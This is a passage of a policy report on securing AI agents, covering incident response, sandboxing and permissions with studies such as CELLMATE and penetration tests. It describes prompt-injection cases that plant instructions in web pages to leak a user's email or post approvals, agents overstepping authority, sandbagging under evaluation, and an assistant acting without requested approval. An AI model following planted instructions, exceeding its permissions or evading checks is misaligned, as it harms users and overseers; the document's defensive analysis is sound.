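NIST published its report on the workshop, Internal Report (IR) 8621, in November. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the workshop had more than 400 participants, and the report examines both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The report identifies future work, including updating SP 800-61, exploring new resources for model developers, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. NIST therefore seems to be extending the existing process and has not settled on a single process for both kinds of incident.

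The same broad stages can probably serve for both, since the agencies built the October practices on SP 800-61 and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, but the work within each stage can be quite different. Robert Saul, who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued in a workshop abstract from NIST (2026) that every phase needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an agent. Recovery needs at least as much rethinking when the agent is the source. After an ordinary infection, a team can often reinstall the software from a clean copy, but a clean copy of the same model may repeat the behaviour. The practices therefore call for operators to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work.

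### The objection that this is general AI safety and can't be tested

Security engineers might object that if no attacker is required, "secure" means little more than "works as it should". In the workshop material, for example, Raunak and Cihon list hallucinations and sycophancy as malfunctions alongside specification gaming, but few people would call sycophancy a security breach. A standard covering all of these would extend to accuracy, fairness and product quality, in which security teams have no special skill.

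The definition of a control incident resolves much of this objection because it covers only significant actions that breach a limit the operator imposed. The support agent exceeds its authority if it pays refunds above its limit without being told to, but giving a wrong delivery date is only a mistake. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, similarly lists "unauthorized decisions" separately from discrimination and user error among unintentional AI incidents. But the definition of a control incident also includes implicit limits, which reasonable people may interpret differently, so a standard would probably have to cover only limits the operator had written down.

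Testing is harder because nobody can list every way an agent might overstep on its own, whereas a red team that simulates an attacker knows what the attacker wants. Mallah proposes observing agents covertly for long periods under realistic conditions. Evaluators would check whether an agent collects more data than its tasks need, shapes what its overseers see, sets up something that would survive a shutdown, or performs worse when it has reason to think it is being evaluated.

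Observation of this kind gives weak assurance about rare breaches. Testers might watch the support agent handle 300 typical tickets without exceeding its authority. If the chance of a breach were 1% on each ticket, they would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one, by the arithmetic used earlier for repeated independent attacks. They could easily miss a lower rate, so a shop with 5,000 tickets a month could still have nearly 50 breaches a month. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the testers would have to watch about 30,000 tickets without a breach.

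Even that calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way during the test as it does in actual use. Mallah concedes that detecting when it doesn't is an open technical problem, but also argues that test results aren't valid unless they control for this. Taken strictly, these two claims would mean that no advanced agent could pass today.

Supporters of this view have a better reply, that testers should test the operator's controls rather than the agent's tendencies. Testers could replace the model with a script that issues forbidden tool calls, then check that the harness rejects each one, the monitor raises an alarm and staff can stop the agent in time. Such a test is repeatable and has a clear pass or fail. It also fits Mallah's preference for deterministic controls as the main defence, and the October practices, which recommend red-teaming the controls and running drills.

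This makes the view partly testable, but it also brings it closer to the idea of enforcing limits outside the model. The test wouldn't show how often a real agent would try to exceed its authority. It also wouldn't catch actions that the software permits but the operator never wanted, which are the cases that motivated the view.

### What the practices offer the people harmed

The opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the practices for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The practices do include some help for outsiders, as NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to set up channels for affected third parties to report incidents. The reporting stage also covers coordinating with those parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

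But all of these steps depend on the organisation whose agent caused the harm, and none is compulsory. If the support agent broke into the parcel company's system, the parcel company would see what looked like an ordinary intrusion. It could investigate its own computers, but the best evidence of what the agent was doing would be in the shop's logs, which the voluntary practices give it no right to see.

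The definition of a control incident has a related weakness, because it depends on the operator's limits. An operator that never forbade its agent to probe other companies' systems could argue that the agent had breached no policy. The words "explicit or implicit" make this argument harder to defend, but an outsider would still have to show what the operator had implicitly required.

Mallah considers voluntary reporting insufficient because organisations have reasons not to disclose their failures. The filing calls for mandatory, lightweight incident reports above a certain capability or scale of use, and for officials to make clear that existing tort, consumer protection and computer fraud laws create liability for developers and deployers. These measures would help the parcel company more than a better definition would, but they need regulators and courts. A technical standard could at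 most specify what a report should contain.

### The support agent closes 40 complaints

Suppose the support agent closes 40 complaints over a weekend without answering them. If the shop had adapted the five stages to its size, it might deal with the incident like this:

1. **Prepare.** Before launch, the shop wrote down that the agent may close a ticket only after replying to it. It also gave staff a way to suspend the agent's account at once.
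2. **Detect.** A daily check compares closed tickets with replies sent and flags the difference on Monday morning.
3. **Respond.** Staff suspend the agent, save the logs and search the weekend's emails for planted instructions. They also check what the shop itself had asked for.
4. **Recover.** The shop changes the ticketing software so that it rejects any attempt to close an unanswered ticket, and tests the change before restarting the agent.
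5. **Report.** Staff reopen the complaints, apologise to the 40 customers and tell the agent's supplier what happened.

The result of the third step determines what kind of incident it was. If an email contained a hidden instruction to close the tickets, it was a prompt injection. If the search finds nothing, it was probably a control incident. The incident is harder to classify if a manager told the agent on Friday to clear the queue by Monday. The manager set a goal but never told the agent to ignore customers, so the closures arguably still count as uninstructed, although a clearer instruction might have prevented them.

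The new rule in the ticketing software closes only this gap. The agent could satisfy it by sending each customer a one-line reply that answers nothing, and the shop would find out only if someone regularly read a sample of the replies.

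## Sandboxing: where the isolation boundary should lie

Operators will probably need a sandbox whichever view of "secure" they take, but deciding where to put its boundary is harder. Engineers can enforce limits at several levels of a computer system, and different information about what the agent is doing is available at each level.

### Where engineers can enforce isolation

The lightest option is to have the operating system restrict a single process, meaning one running program and any programs it starts. macOS has a built-in framework for this, Seatbelt, and Linux developers often use the tool bubblewrap. The operating system checks each attempt to open a file or a connection against rules fixed in advance. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes the loss of speed as minimal, though some programs don't work under the limits.

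A container gives a group of programs their own view of the files and network but shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let an attacker out. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates virtual machines as giving the strongest separation but taking the most work to set up, unless a provider hosts them. Some products fall in between. gVisor, an option described in Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, passes a container's system calls (its requests to the kernel) to a separate, sandboxed kernel.

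A network allowlist names the sites or addresses that the agent may contact. It works best with limits on file access. Anthropic points out that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's secret keys, and that without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

Finally, software can check individual web requests. A request identifies an operation on a particular website, such as deleting a project, so the rules can be much more specific.

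| Boundary | What it can observe | What it stops | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system limits on a process | The files, connections and system calls of each command | Writes outside chosen folders; unapproved connections | Low, but a few tools won't run | Tools that run outside the limits; flaws in the shared kernel |
| Container | The same, for a group of programs | Access to host files that nobody has shared with it | Medium | Flaws in the shared kernel; secrets left inside |
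| Virtual machine | Traffic in and out of a complete system | Most routes to the host, including attacks on its kernel | High, unless a provider hosts it | Misuse of the data and connections the operator allows in |
| Network allowlist | Site names or addresses, usually without the encrypted contents | Connections to unapproved sites | Someone has to maintain the list | Data sent to an approved site |
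| Web requests | The site, operation and inputs of each request | Specific actions, such as deleting a project | Someone has to list the operations of every site | Harmful content in a permitted action |

### The semantic gap

A sandbox doesn't check what passes through the connections it allows. If the shop's firewall lets the support agent reach only the customer database and the mail server, a proper reply and a stolen record can both go to the mail server as encrypted data. The shop's rule is about customers and their records, but the firewall handles addresses and bytes, a mismatch that computer scientists call the semantic gap.

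Claude Code's network filter has the same limitation. It allows or blocks a connection based on the site name the program supplies, and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out. A program can also use "domain fronting", in which it names an approved site but has its traffic delivered to a different one. An operator can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but the proxy would still have to distinguish an order update from a leak.

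The support agent's harness can check the recipient and message in each tool call. Rules for a browser agent's clicks and keystrokes are much harder to write, because a click at the same point on the screen might open an email or delete it. Christodorescu and colleagues add that rules written at too high a level may not be specific enough for a program to enforce.

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) analyses an attack on OpenAI's browser agent Operator that illustrates the difficulty. A user asks the agent to investigate an issue on a public GitHub page, where anyone can post. The issue contains instructions to find the user's private email address on another site, Hacker News, and send it to the attacker. Blocking direct access to Hacker News, an obvious defence, failed when the researchers tried it with a different browser agent, which reached the site through a search engine.

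### CELLMATE: checking web requests

Meng and colleagues' own design, CELLMATE, ignores the clicks and checks the web requests that result from them. However the agent reaches the "place order" button, the browser has to send the website a request to place the order. The system works like this:

1. A website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which lists the requests that matter for security and gives each one a meaningful name, such as "PlaceOrder".
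2. The developers, or another trusted party, write policies that allow an action, deny it or attach a condition. One policy might allow an order only if the total is below a chosen amount.
3. When the user states a task, a language model selects the smallest set of policies that covers it. The model reads only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so text planted on a web page can't affect its choice. The user then confirms the selection.
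4. A browser extension intercepts every request in the agent's session and applies the policies. It also blocks sites that the task doesn't need.

Even a simple spending limit takes some care to enforce. A $50 limit on each order would permit two orders of $49, so the extension can also count orders. Amazon shows the total on the checkout page but doesn't include it in the request that places the order, so the extension has to read the total from the page and make sure it is up to date.

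The researchers tested the third step on 209 shopping, travel and software-development tasks. Three models each chose exactly the right policies at least 94% of the time in every category. Filling in the conditions was harder. On the 32 shopping tasks that needed a value such as a price limit, the models got both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of cases. One model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart. A user who reads the confirmation might catch a mistake like that.

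To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely. They wrote 12 scripts that tried to do damage on the software-development site GitLab, for example by deleting a project or creating an access token, while the active policies covered only reading and writing issues. CELLMATE blocked all 12. It increased the loading time for a series of pages by 7% to 15%, depending on the length of the sitemap. This delay matters little when the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model.

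All 12 attacks needed an action that the policies forbade, so the result can't show how many real attacks CELLMATE would stop. The evaluation excluded the benchmark's Reddit attacks, where posting a comment was legitimate and only the content was harmful. An agent allowed to comment on an issue could still paste a secret into its comment. CELLMATE therefore only narrows the semantic gap, and leaves data tracking to information-flow control.

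CELLMATE also depends on websites to cooperate. The researchers wrote their GitLab sitemap by hand, with 51 operations. Where a sitemap has gaps, the user has only the protection that browsers offer today. It also can't check WebSocket traffic, which many sites use for live updates, because each site encodes it differently.

Meng and colleagues hope that agent sitemaps will become a public standard. Websites could instead offer agents well-defined tools through MCP, but the researchers doubt this will happen soon, noting that it took about two decades for most websites to adopt encryption. The same doubt applies to sitemaps, although writing a sitemap should take less work than building a new interface.

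### Four open-source agents compared

Operating systems have long had to contain users and programs that nobody can fully trust. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) draws on this experience to assess personal assistants that run on a user's own computer and accept add-ons called skills. It compares the model to an untrusted user, the harness to the kernel, and tools to system calls. A secure harness should therefore protect its resources even when an attacker controls the model.

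The researchers chose the most popular GitHub project from each of four design types and tried 16 attacks. The attacker was either another person who could message the agent or the author of a malicious skill. Before each test, the researchers restored the agent's virtual machine to a clean state. A monitor in the operating system recorded whether the harmful event occurred. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

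| Agent | Design | Main isolation mechanisms | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | General-purpose assistant | Optional sandbox, not in use by default | 16 of 16 |
| IronClaw | Security-focused rewrite | Sandbox for individual tools; allowlist of web addresses; four broad permissions | 7 of the 12 that applied |
| Nanobot | Minimal code | Small core; Linux sandbox, off by default but switched on for the tests | 7 of the 15 that applied |
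| NemoClaw | Nvidia's wrapper around OpenClaw | Sandbox around the whole agent; network filter; credentials out of its direct reach | 11 of 16 |

The comparison between OpenClaw and NemoClaw is the most informative, because NemoClaw runs OpenClaw unmodified inside a container. The wrapper stopped five attacks. Four targeted the agent's code, settings or stored secrets, and the other made it fetch an arbitrary web address. The comparison only roughly measures what the wrapper adds, because the researchers reached the two agents through different messaging services.

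NemoClaw's sandbox gave no protection against the five attacks between users or between skills, because they took place entirely inside it. The shop could have the same problem. If two customers' conversations share one agent's memory and files, a virtual machine around that agent won't stop one customer from reading the other's order.

Two attacks succeeded against all four agents. One extracted another user's data, and the other made the agent send a message to a stranger. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a separate context containing only the data it needs, much as an operating system gives each process its own memory. None of the four agents does this.

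Pirch and colleagues conclude that each agent has adopted only some of the available protections, and that combining mechanisms already in use would improve security without new research. Four of the attacks didn't apply to IronClaw because it has fewer features, which accounts for some of its result.

The main tests used an open-weight Qwen model. When the researchers repeated them with GPT-5.5, successful attacks fell from 16 to 5 on OpenClaw, but only from 7 to 6 on IronClaw. The stronger model evidently provided some of the protection that OpenClaw's harness lacked. However, the researchers did little to adapt the attacks to GPT-5.5, so a determined attacker would probably have succeeded more often.

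### What penetration testers found in two commercial products

Companies that sell agents usually review their code more formally than open-source projects do, but Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, found similar weaknesses in two proprietary products that their team at IBM Research tested in 2025.

The first was an assistant that diagnoses software bugs and proposes fixes. Its developers had restricted it to a list of approved commands, but some of those commands could start other programs, so the testers could run code of their choice. The container should then have limited the damage, but it could connect to an outside server and reach cloud storage that held copies of the code projects registered with the assistant.

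The second product was a platform on which customers build their own agents. It ran customers' code by design, so almost everything depended on the container. The testers found several gaps:

- The container placed no limits on outgoing connections and filtered few system calls.
- It still contained certificates and details of the company's internal services.
- Its storage survived from one session to the next, so one customer might find files left by another.

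The developers of the bug-fixing assistant assumed that their cloud system was safe enough because it already hosted ordinary applications. Its monitoring looked for suspicious activity from outside, so it raised no alarm about commands from the company's trusted service.

Two products are too few to show how common these gaps are, and the companies may have since fixed them. But the mistakes are ordinary, and other teams could easily make them. Eykholt and colleagues recommend sandboxing every agent deployment, with restricted accounts, limits on system calls, and outgoing connections only to approved addresses. They also want researchers to supply ready-made, hardened sandboxes, because most developers can't be expected to become experts in agent security.

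### What current products do by default

Two of the best-known coding agents have opposite sandboxing defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default runs commands on a user's own computer under operating-system limits that block network access and normally allow writing only to the current workspace. Claude Code has a comparable sandbox for shell commands, but Anthropic leaves it off by default. Until the user or an administrator turns it on, Claude Code relies on approval prompts and other permission rules.

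| Product | Isolation | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, on the user's computer | Operating-system limits on commands, with no network access | On |
| Codex, in the cloud | Container, offline while the agent works | On |
| Claude Code, on the user's computer | Operating-system limits on shell commands | Off |
| Claude Code, in the cloud | Virtual machine with a network allowlist | On |
| OpenClaw | Docker container or a remote system | Off |
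| Docker Sandboxes | Small virtual machine with its own kernel | On, since the product is itself a sandbox |

The OpenClaw entry comes from the project's own documentation. Docker sandboxes can run agents from several companies, and by default the agents run without asking for approval, on the theory that the virtual machine provides the safety. Google's Gemini CLI offers several kinds of isolation, but a user who wants gVisor has to install and select it.

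An agent's isolation depends on more than whether its sandbox is on. Claude Code's file tools and local MCP servers run outside its sandbox even when the sandbox is on. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, though administrators can set the program to exit instead. Codex users can remove both the sandbox and the approval prompts with a single option, which OpenAI advises against using.

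The same sandbox with the same settings can also protect different files on different operating systems. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which encloses all of Claude Code, blocks changes to certain sensitive files. On macOS it checks each write as it happens, but on Linux it builds its list of protected files at launch, so it doesn't cover a code project that the agent downloads later.

Cloud versions can go further because the provider controls the whole environment. Codex in the cloud uses the network to install software during a set-up phase, then removes any stored secrets and disconnects before the agent starts work. A hijacked agent would not find the secrets, and it would have no way to send anything out unless the operator had enabled internet access.

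### Whether to require a minimum

Pirch and colleagues argue that a system should be secure without special configuration, because ordinary users can't be expected to understand the settings. Their results give this some support. All five attacks in their sandboxing category worked against OpenClaw with its default settings, but only 2 of the 15 attempts against the other three agents did. NIST, NSA and CISA add another reason in their October practices, which tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations.

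Some organisations already set themselves a minimum level of isolation. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex inside the sandbox, and allows connections only to expected destinations unless someone approves a new one. For agents that run code, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises customers to use isolated computing, such as virtual machines, with separate environments for users who must not share data.

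The argument against a common minimum is that agents need protection from different things. Anthropic advises users to choose an approach based on their threat model. Operating-system limits may be enough for a developer who watches each command, but an agent that works unattended with its prompts off needs a boundary around all its tools. The shop's support agent can't run commands, so a virtual machine would do little to prevent its main risk, a customer record being sent out through the mail tool. Only agents with a browser need checks on web requests. A strict minimum could also disrupt ordinary work, since some development tools won't run inside a sandbox, and users might then turn the sandbox off.

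The penetration tests suggest a further difficulty. Both products ran their agents in containers, so both would have met a rule that said "agents must run in a container". A useful minimum would have to specify results and leave the choice of technology to the operator. For agents that run code, it might include these requirements:

- Commands can write only to folders, and connect only to addresses, that the operator has listed.
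- One user's session can't reach another user's files or conversations.
- The environment contains no passwords or keys that the task doesn't need.
- The agent can't weaken the boundary, and it doesn't run if the boundary fails to start.

Testers could check each of these with scripted attacks, as Meng and colleagues did, and use a monitor like that of Pirch and colleagues to record whether any attack succeeds. The operator would still have to set requirements about the meaning of an action, such as who may receive a customer's record.

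There is much more evidence about attacks than about how stopping them affects agents' work. Pirch and colleagues didn't measure whether the better-protected agents completed fewer tasks. Meng and colleagues measured the delay that CELLMATE causes, but not its effect on a wide range of ordinary work. So neither side can yet show how burdensome a minimum standard would be. A direct test would give one agent the same tasks and attacks behind each kind of boundary, and count how many tasks and how many attacks succeed.

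## Permissions: how an agent's authority is granted and limited

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but the operator still has to decide what the agent may do with that access. If the support agent can connect to the payment system, for example, the operator needs a rule for whether it may issue a particular refund to a particular customer.

### Four steps from a name to an action

Suppose a member of the shop's staff asks the support agent to refund £15 on order 1182. Four things should happen before the money moves:

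1. The shop identifies the agent. It has already given the agent its own entry in a register, separate from any employee's, which records who is responsible for it and which tools it has.
2. The harness authenticates the agent to the payment system, for example by signing a message with a private key that no other program holds.
3. The member of staff delegates some of their own authority. The agent gets a token, a small piece of data showing that it may issue refunds on that person's behalf.
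4. The payment system authorises the specific action. It checks that order 1182 qualifies for a refund, that £15 is under the limit, and that this member of staff could have approved it.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) covers authentication separately from authorisation and delegation, using an agent that processes invoices as its example. It also covers the lifecycle of an agent's identity, which matters because someone has to revoke the agent's credentials when a business stops using the agent.

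Separating the steps matters because an attack can pass most of them. If an instruction planted in an email causes an agent to request a refund, the agent is still genuine, its signature is valid and the delegation is real, so only the check on the action itself can stop the payment, and only if the rule is specific enough.

Delegation is also less clear when the request comes from a customer, who has no staff authority to pass on. Michael and Roesner point out that a customer service agent serves people with conflicting goals, so no single user's wishes should determine its permissions. They cite a 2026 case in which hackers used Meta's AI support bot to take over Instagram accounts.

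### Why existing credentials give an agent too much

Most of the proposals build on OAuth 2.0, the standard behind screens that ask whether an app may access a user's calendar. The user logs in with the calendar provider and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The provider then issues an access token, which the app presents with each request, so the app never needs the user's password.

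This suits a fixed application because its developers decided in advance what it would do with the token. A calendar app with permission to edit events has a limited set of functions, all written before the user clicked "allow". An agent's use of the same token depends on its task and on whatever it reads while working. The token's scope may be much wider than any one task needs, and an attacker who hijacks the agent can use all of it.

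Granting permissions by role causes a similar problem. A company might let everyone in its accounts department delete old invoices, because employees delete a few at a time and would probably question an order to delete them all. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two of its identity specialists, warns that agents work much faster than people and may try several unexpected routes to a goal. An agent with broad access could delete an entire dataset, and even one with narrow access might find a forgotten password and use it to gain more.

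Many operators give the agent a password or a permanent key instead of choosing scopes or roles, because it is quicker. The table compares these shortcuts with better options.

| Credential | What it allows | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's password | Everything the employee may do, in the employee's name | Impersonate the employee until someone changes the password |
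| A static API key, a fixed code for calling a service | Usually the whole service | Use the service until someone cancels the key |
| A bearer token, which works for whoever presents it | The scopes attached to it | Use those scopes until the token expires |
| A token tied to a private key | The same scopes | Little, without the private key |

A shared password also weakens accountability. If the agent logs in as an employee, the shop can't easily tell whether the agent or the employee issued a refund, and the employee can plausibly deny it. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it. The same concern applies when an agent runs under a user's account on a laptop, as many developers find convenient.

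Several newer specifications address parts of the problem. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a private key, as in the last row of the table. Rich Authorization Requests let an application request much narrower permission than a scope, such as one refund of up to £20. Transaction Tokens, still in development, would carry the details of a request from one system to the next, so that authority can be narrowed as people and agents pass it on. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens.

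These improvements are useful, but most of them help only if someone already knows which permissions the agent needs. Working that out may be the hardest part when an agent takes new tasks in ordinary language.

### Commenting on GitLab issue 745

Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a small task for a browser agent. A user who is logged in to GitLab asks the agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. But an agent that takes over the user's browser session can do everything the user can, including deleting projects.

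The user then asks for a summary of issue 745. The right permissions change, even though the page is the same:

| Permission | To write the comment | To write the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Open and read issue 745 | Yes | Yes |
| Comment on issue 745 | Yes, once | No |
| Read other issues | No | Perhaps, if issue 745 depends on one |
| Anything else in GitLab or the browser | No | No |

Summarising an issue requires less authority than commenting on it, so when an agent moves from commenting to summarising, the system should withdraw its permission to write. A system that only adds permissions as tasks arrive would leave that permission in place. Suppose a stranger has written on the issue page that anyone who summarises the issue should also post "approved for release". An agent that followed this instruction could use the old permission to post the approval under the user's name.

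Leftover permissions can also be dangerous in combination, even when each was reasonable for its own task. If issue 745 is public and the user next asks about a private issue, the agent could read confidential text and post it publicly.

Working out the new permissions is risky too, because the agent's context now contains the stranger's text, and the stranger can use it to argue for more access. There are at least three ways to deal with this:

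- The system can clear the context and start again, although the agent then loses what it has learned. This would work here because the user named the issue, but not if the user had written "summarise it".
- The system can keep the context but set permissions using only the user's own messages, as CELLMATE does. This also works for issue 745. It fails when the page reveals that the issue depends on another one, because the reason to open the second issue then comes from untrusted text.
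- The system can let untrusted text suggest a permission, then have ordinary software work out what the change would add. It might accept reading a second issue in the same public project, but send a request to write anything to the user.

The third way requires a language in which software can compare one set of permissions with another. Developing such languages for different types of agents and predicting the permissions securely are both open research problems, according to Christodorescu and colleagues.

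### What users choose and what products enforce

In their survey *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner argue that one set of rules can't suit every user. For example, a rule might let an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines' websites. That would frustrate a customer of a small travel agency, but it would be too permissive for someone who never wants an agent to send their passport number.

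The review covers 21 of 30 candidates found between April and early June 2026 by following citations from influential papers. For each, it records how users state their wishes, how the system turns those wishes into rules, and how it enforces the rules.

Twelve of the 21 systems try to reduce users' effort. Six of these let people write rules in ordinary language, and most of the others predict the rules from the request or the situation. Twelve of the 21 have deterministic enforcement, though nobody has formally verified that the enforcement software is correct. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. A user who realised halfway through a long task that they had granted too much would often be unable to revoke it.

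Michael and Roesner also tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, comparing the on-screen settings with what the agents did.

| Agent | What the user can set | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, chat | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes went ahead without asking |
| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder, when the agent asks | No way within the app to withdraw access from a session; old sessions keep it when reopened |
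| Codex | Approval prompts, or automatic review by a model | Automatic review is off by default, but covers every tool in the session when on |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action that needs permission | No way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permissions for its remote browser | It opened Gmail freely, which needed permission in chat mode |

The clearest mismatch was in Claude's chat product. With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking. Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the prompt. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the browser's log showed that the request had been marked as not requiring approval. An unsent draft does little harm, but the setting didn't do what its name suggests, and the only way to prevent this was to block the tool.

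Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend towards one of two extremes, either asking the user very often or handing the decision to a model that the user can barely see or control. The study covered only five agents from two companies, and the researchers couldn't inspect the products' code. The companies may also have changed the products since. But the study shows that checking the settings screen isn't enough to assess an agent's permissions. A standard would have to require testers to select each setting, attempt the action and record whether it went ahead.

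### Approval fatigue

When an agent must ask a person before each important action, the person may approve requests without reading them, as ITU's workshop noted. This weakens a safeguard that seems the safest option and is easy to explain to an auditor. Michael and Roesner cite research on "privacy fatigue", which found that people who face too many prompts tend to ignore warnings or grant too much access. NIST compares the problem to login attacks in which a thief with a stolen password sends repeated confirmation requests to the victim's phone. Some victims eventually press "approve" just to stop the messages.

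This evidence comes from other kinds of software, so it can't show how often people approve harmful actions by agents. The problem is likely to be at least as bad with agents, because they can generate requests faster than a person can consider them. If the support agent handled 200 emails a day with three tool calls each, staff would have to review 600 calls. At ten seconds each, that would take 100 minutes, and ten seconds is barely enough to read a customer's message. If staff reviewed only refunds, and one email in 20 led to a refund, they would have ten decisions a day and time to consider each one properly.

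Asking people to approve fewer actions is only safe if something else checks the actions they no longer review. The shop can't stop reviewing replies to customers, because a reply could contain another customer's record. It could have software check each reply's recipient and the source of its data, as in the information-flow designs described earlier, and have people review only the refunds.

Users can also approve a whole plan at once. NIST mentions "flight plans", which some model providers are developing to reduce approval prompts. For example, a user might approve a plan to read ten invoices, add up the totals and write one summary. One decision replaces a dozen interruptions, but the agent must stick to the plan or come back for approval when it learns something new.

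Requests to the user can also be a way to steal information. MCP's elicitation feature can prompt the user for more input during a task. This is helpful when the agent needs to know which of two addresses to use, but the same prompt could be used to request a password. According to NIST, the protocol specifically warns against using elicitation for sensitive information. A warning works only if developers follow it, so a standard would do better to require that users enter passwords only on the login page of the service concerned.

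### NIST's identity project and MCP

NIST's main work on this subject is a planned project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, described the idea in February and took comments until 2 April. They propose to apply existing identity standards to agents, and list five areas of interest:

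- telling agents apart from people, and from each other
- granting permissions and enforcing them
- linking an agent to the person whose authority it uses
- logging actions under the agent's own identity
- tracking where prompts and data came from, so that the system can take this into account before allowing an action

The last area goes beyond ordinary identity management. It would let a payment system treat a staff member's refund request differently from one in a stranger's email, even though the same agent submits both.

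Much about agent permissions is undecided. In their paper, Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. They also ask what happens when an agent combines data from several sources, since the combined answer might reveal something the user isn't allowed to know even if each document is harmless by itself.

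Galluzzo's August post, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), reports that the paper received over 600 formal responses. It draws on them to criticise five habits: sharing credentials, using permanent keys, granting broad access, running agents under users' own accounts, and relying too heavily on human approval. The next post in the series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), was published on 27 October and covers how organisations should design the systems that manage agents' identities.

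None of these documents sets requirements. The planned result is a practice guide with worked examples, which could inform later standards. The project starts with agents inside a single organisation, where the operator controls both the agent and most of the systems it uses, and leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. The shop could therefore use the guide for its own support agent, but it would be less helpful for dealing with a customer's personal agent that asks for a refund.

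NIST acknowledges that consumer agents are a harder problem than agents used inside an organisation. A shop has little control over a customer's agent, and may not be able to tell it from the customer if the two share a password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is in the early stages of exploring agent credentials tied to a user's identity. IEEE's P3763 may eventually help when agents from different companies interact. Even large organisations have yet to solve the problem for their own agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies.

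MCP already puts some of these ideas into practice. Booth and colleagues describe OAuth as MCP's primary method for authorising an agent's access, and note that the specification follows the draft of OAuth 2.1, which brings together OAuth's later security advice. An agent can therefore connect to a company's tools with a limited, expiring token instead of a shared password. But each service defines its own scopes, so a mail service might offer a single scope that covers reading, sending and deleting messages.

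### What the proposals leave open

NIST, the Coalition for Secure AI and the developers of MCP are working toward broadly the same requirements for agents. An agent should prove its identity, receive authority that someone can trace and revoke, and use credentials that grant narrow access and expire soon. Companies already do this for other software, so it requires little new invention.

Existing standards offer less help in describing what an agent may do. Suppose the shop's agent may "read orders" and the parcel company's agent may "view shipments". Neither phrase specifies whether the agent may see a customer's home address or pass it on. Rich Authorization Requests provide a structure for detailed permissions, but each service still chooses the terms. AuthZEN, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, standardises how one program queries another about whether an action is allowed, but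 not the names of the actions, so two companies can exchange valid queries and interpret them differently.

The OpenID Foundation (2026) described a related gap to NIST. Its group on agent threats is concerned about systems that rely on fine-grained answers from identity infrastructure that is "still maturing in its use and deployment". For example, an agent's developer may assume that the mail server can restrict the agent to one conversation, when the server can only grant access to the whole mailbox.

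Time limits are another weak point because a token can remain valid after the task is finished. If the GitLab agent receives a one-hour token and posts its comment in 20 seconds, it keeps permission to write for more than 59 minutes after the task ends. The harness could cancel the token as soon as the comment appears, but it would need a reliable signal that the task was over. That signal is easy to get for a single comment but much harder for a task such as "keep an eye on this project".

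South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* has separate use cases for recursive delegation, in which one agent passes authority to another, and for agents acting for several users at once. The usual principle is that authority should shrink with each delegation. To enforce this, a system has to tell whether one permission is narrower than another, which again requires a common way to describe permissions.

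### Fixed, task-specific or user-approved permissions

Researchers also disagree about when to set an agent's limits. Fixed permissions are the easiest to test, because an inspector can read the rules once and try to break them. They suit a support agent better than a general assistant.

Task-specific permissions come closest to least privilege, as the GitLab example shows, but something, usually a language model, has to predict which permissions a task needs. If the prediction is too narrow, the agent fails at a legitimate task. If it is too broad, an attacker can use the extra access. A user can check the prediction, but may approve it without reading it.

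When users approve an agent's permissions themselves, they can decide according to their own preferences and allow unusual actions that no rule covers. But they don't always know enough to judge a request. Someone who sees "Send this email?" may not realise that a sentence in the email came from a confidential file.

These approaches can work together if each has a limited role. The support agent might have a fixed limit on its permissions that rules out deleting records. Within that limit, it would get access to one customer's orders for one conversation, and staff would approve refunds. Neither a customer's email nor a hurried member of staff could raise the limit. A personal assistant needs a higher limit because its owner might ask for almost anything, so it depends more on accurate predictions and careful approval.

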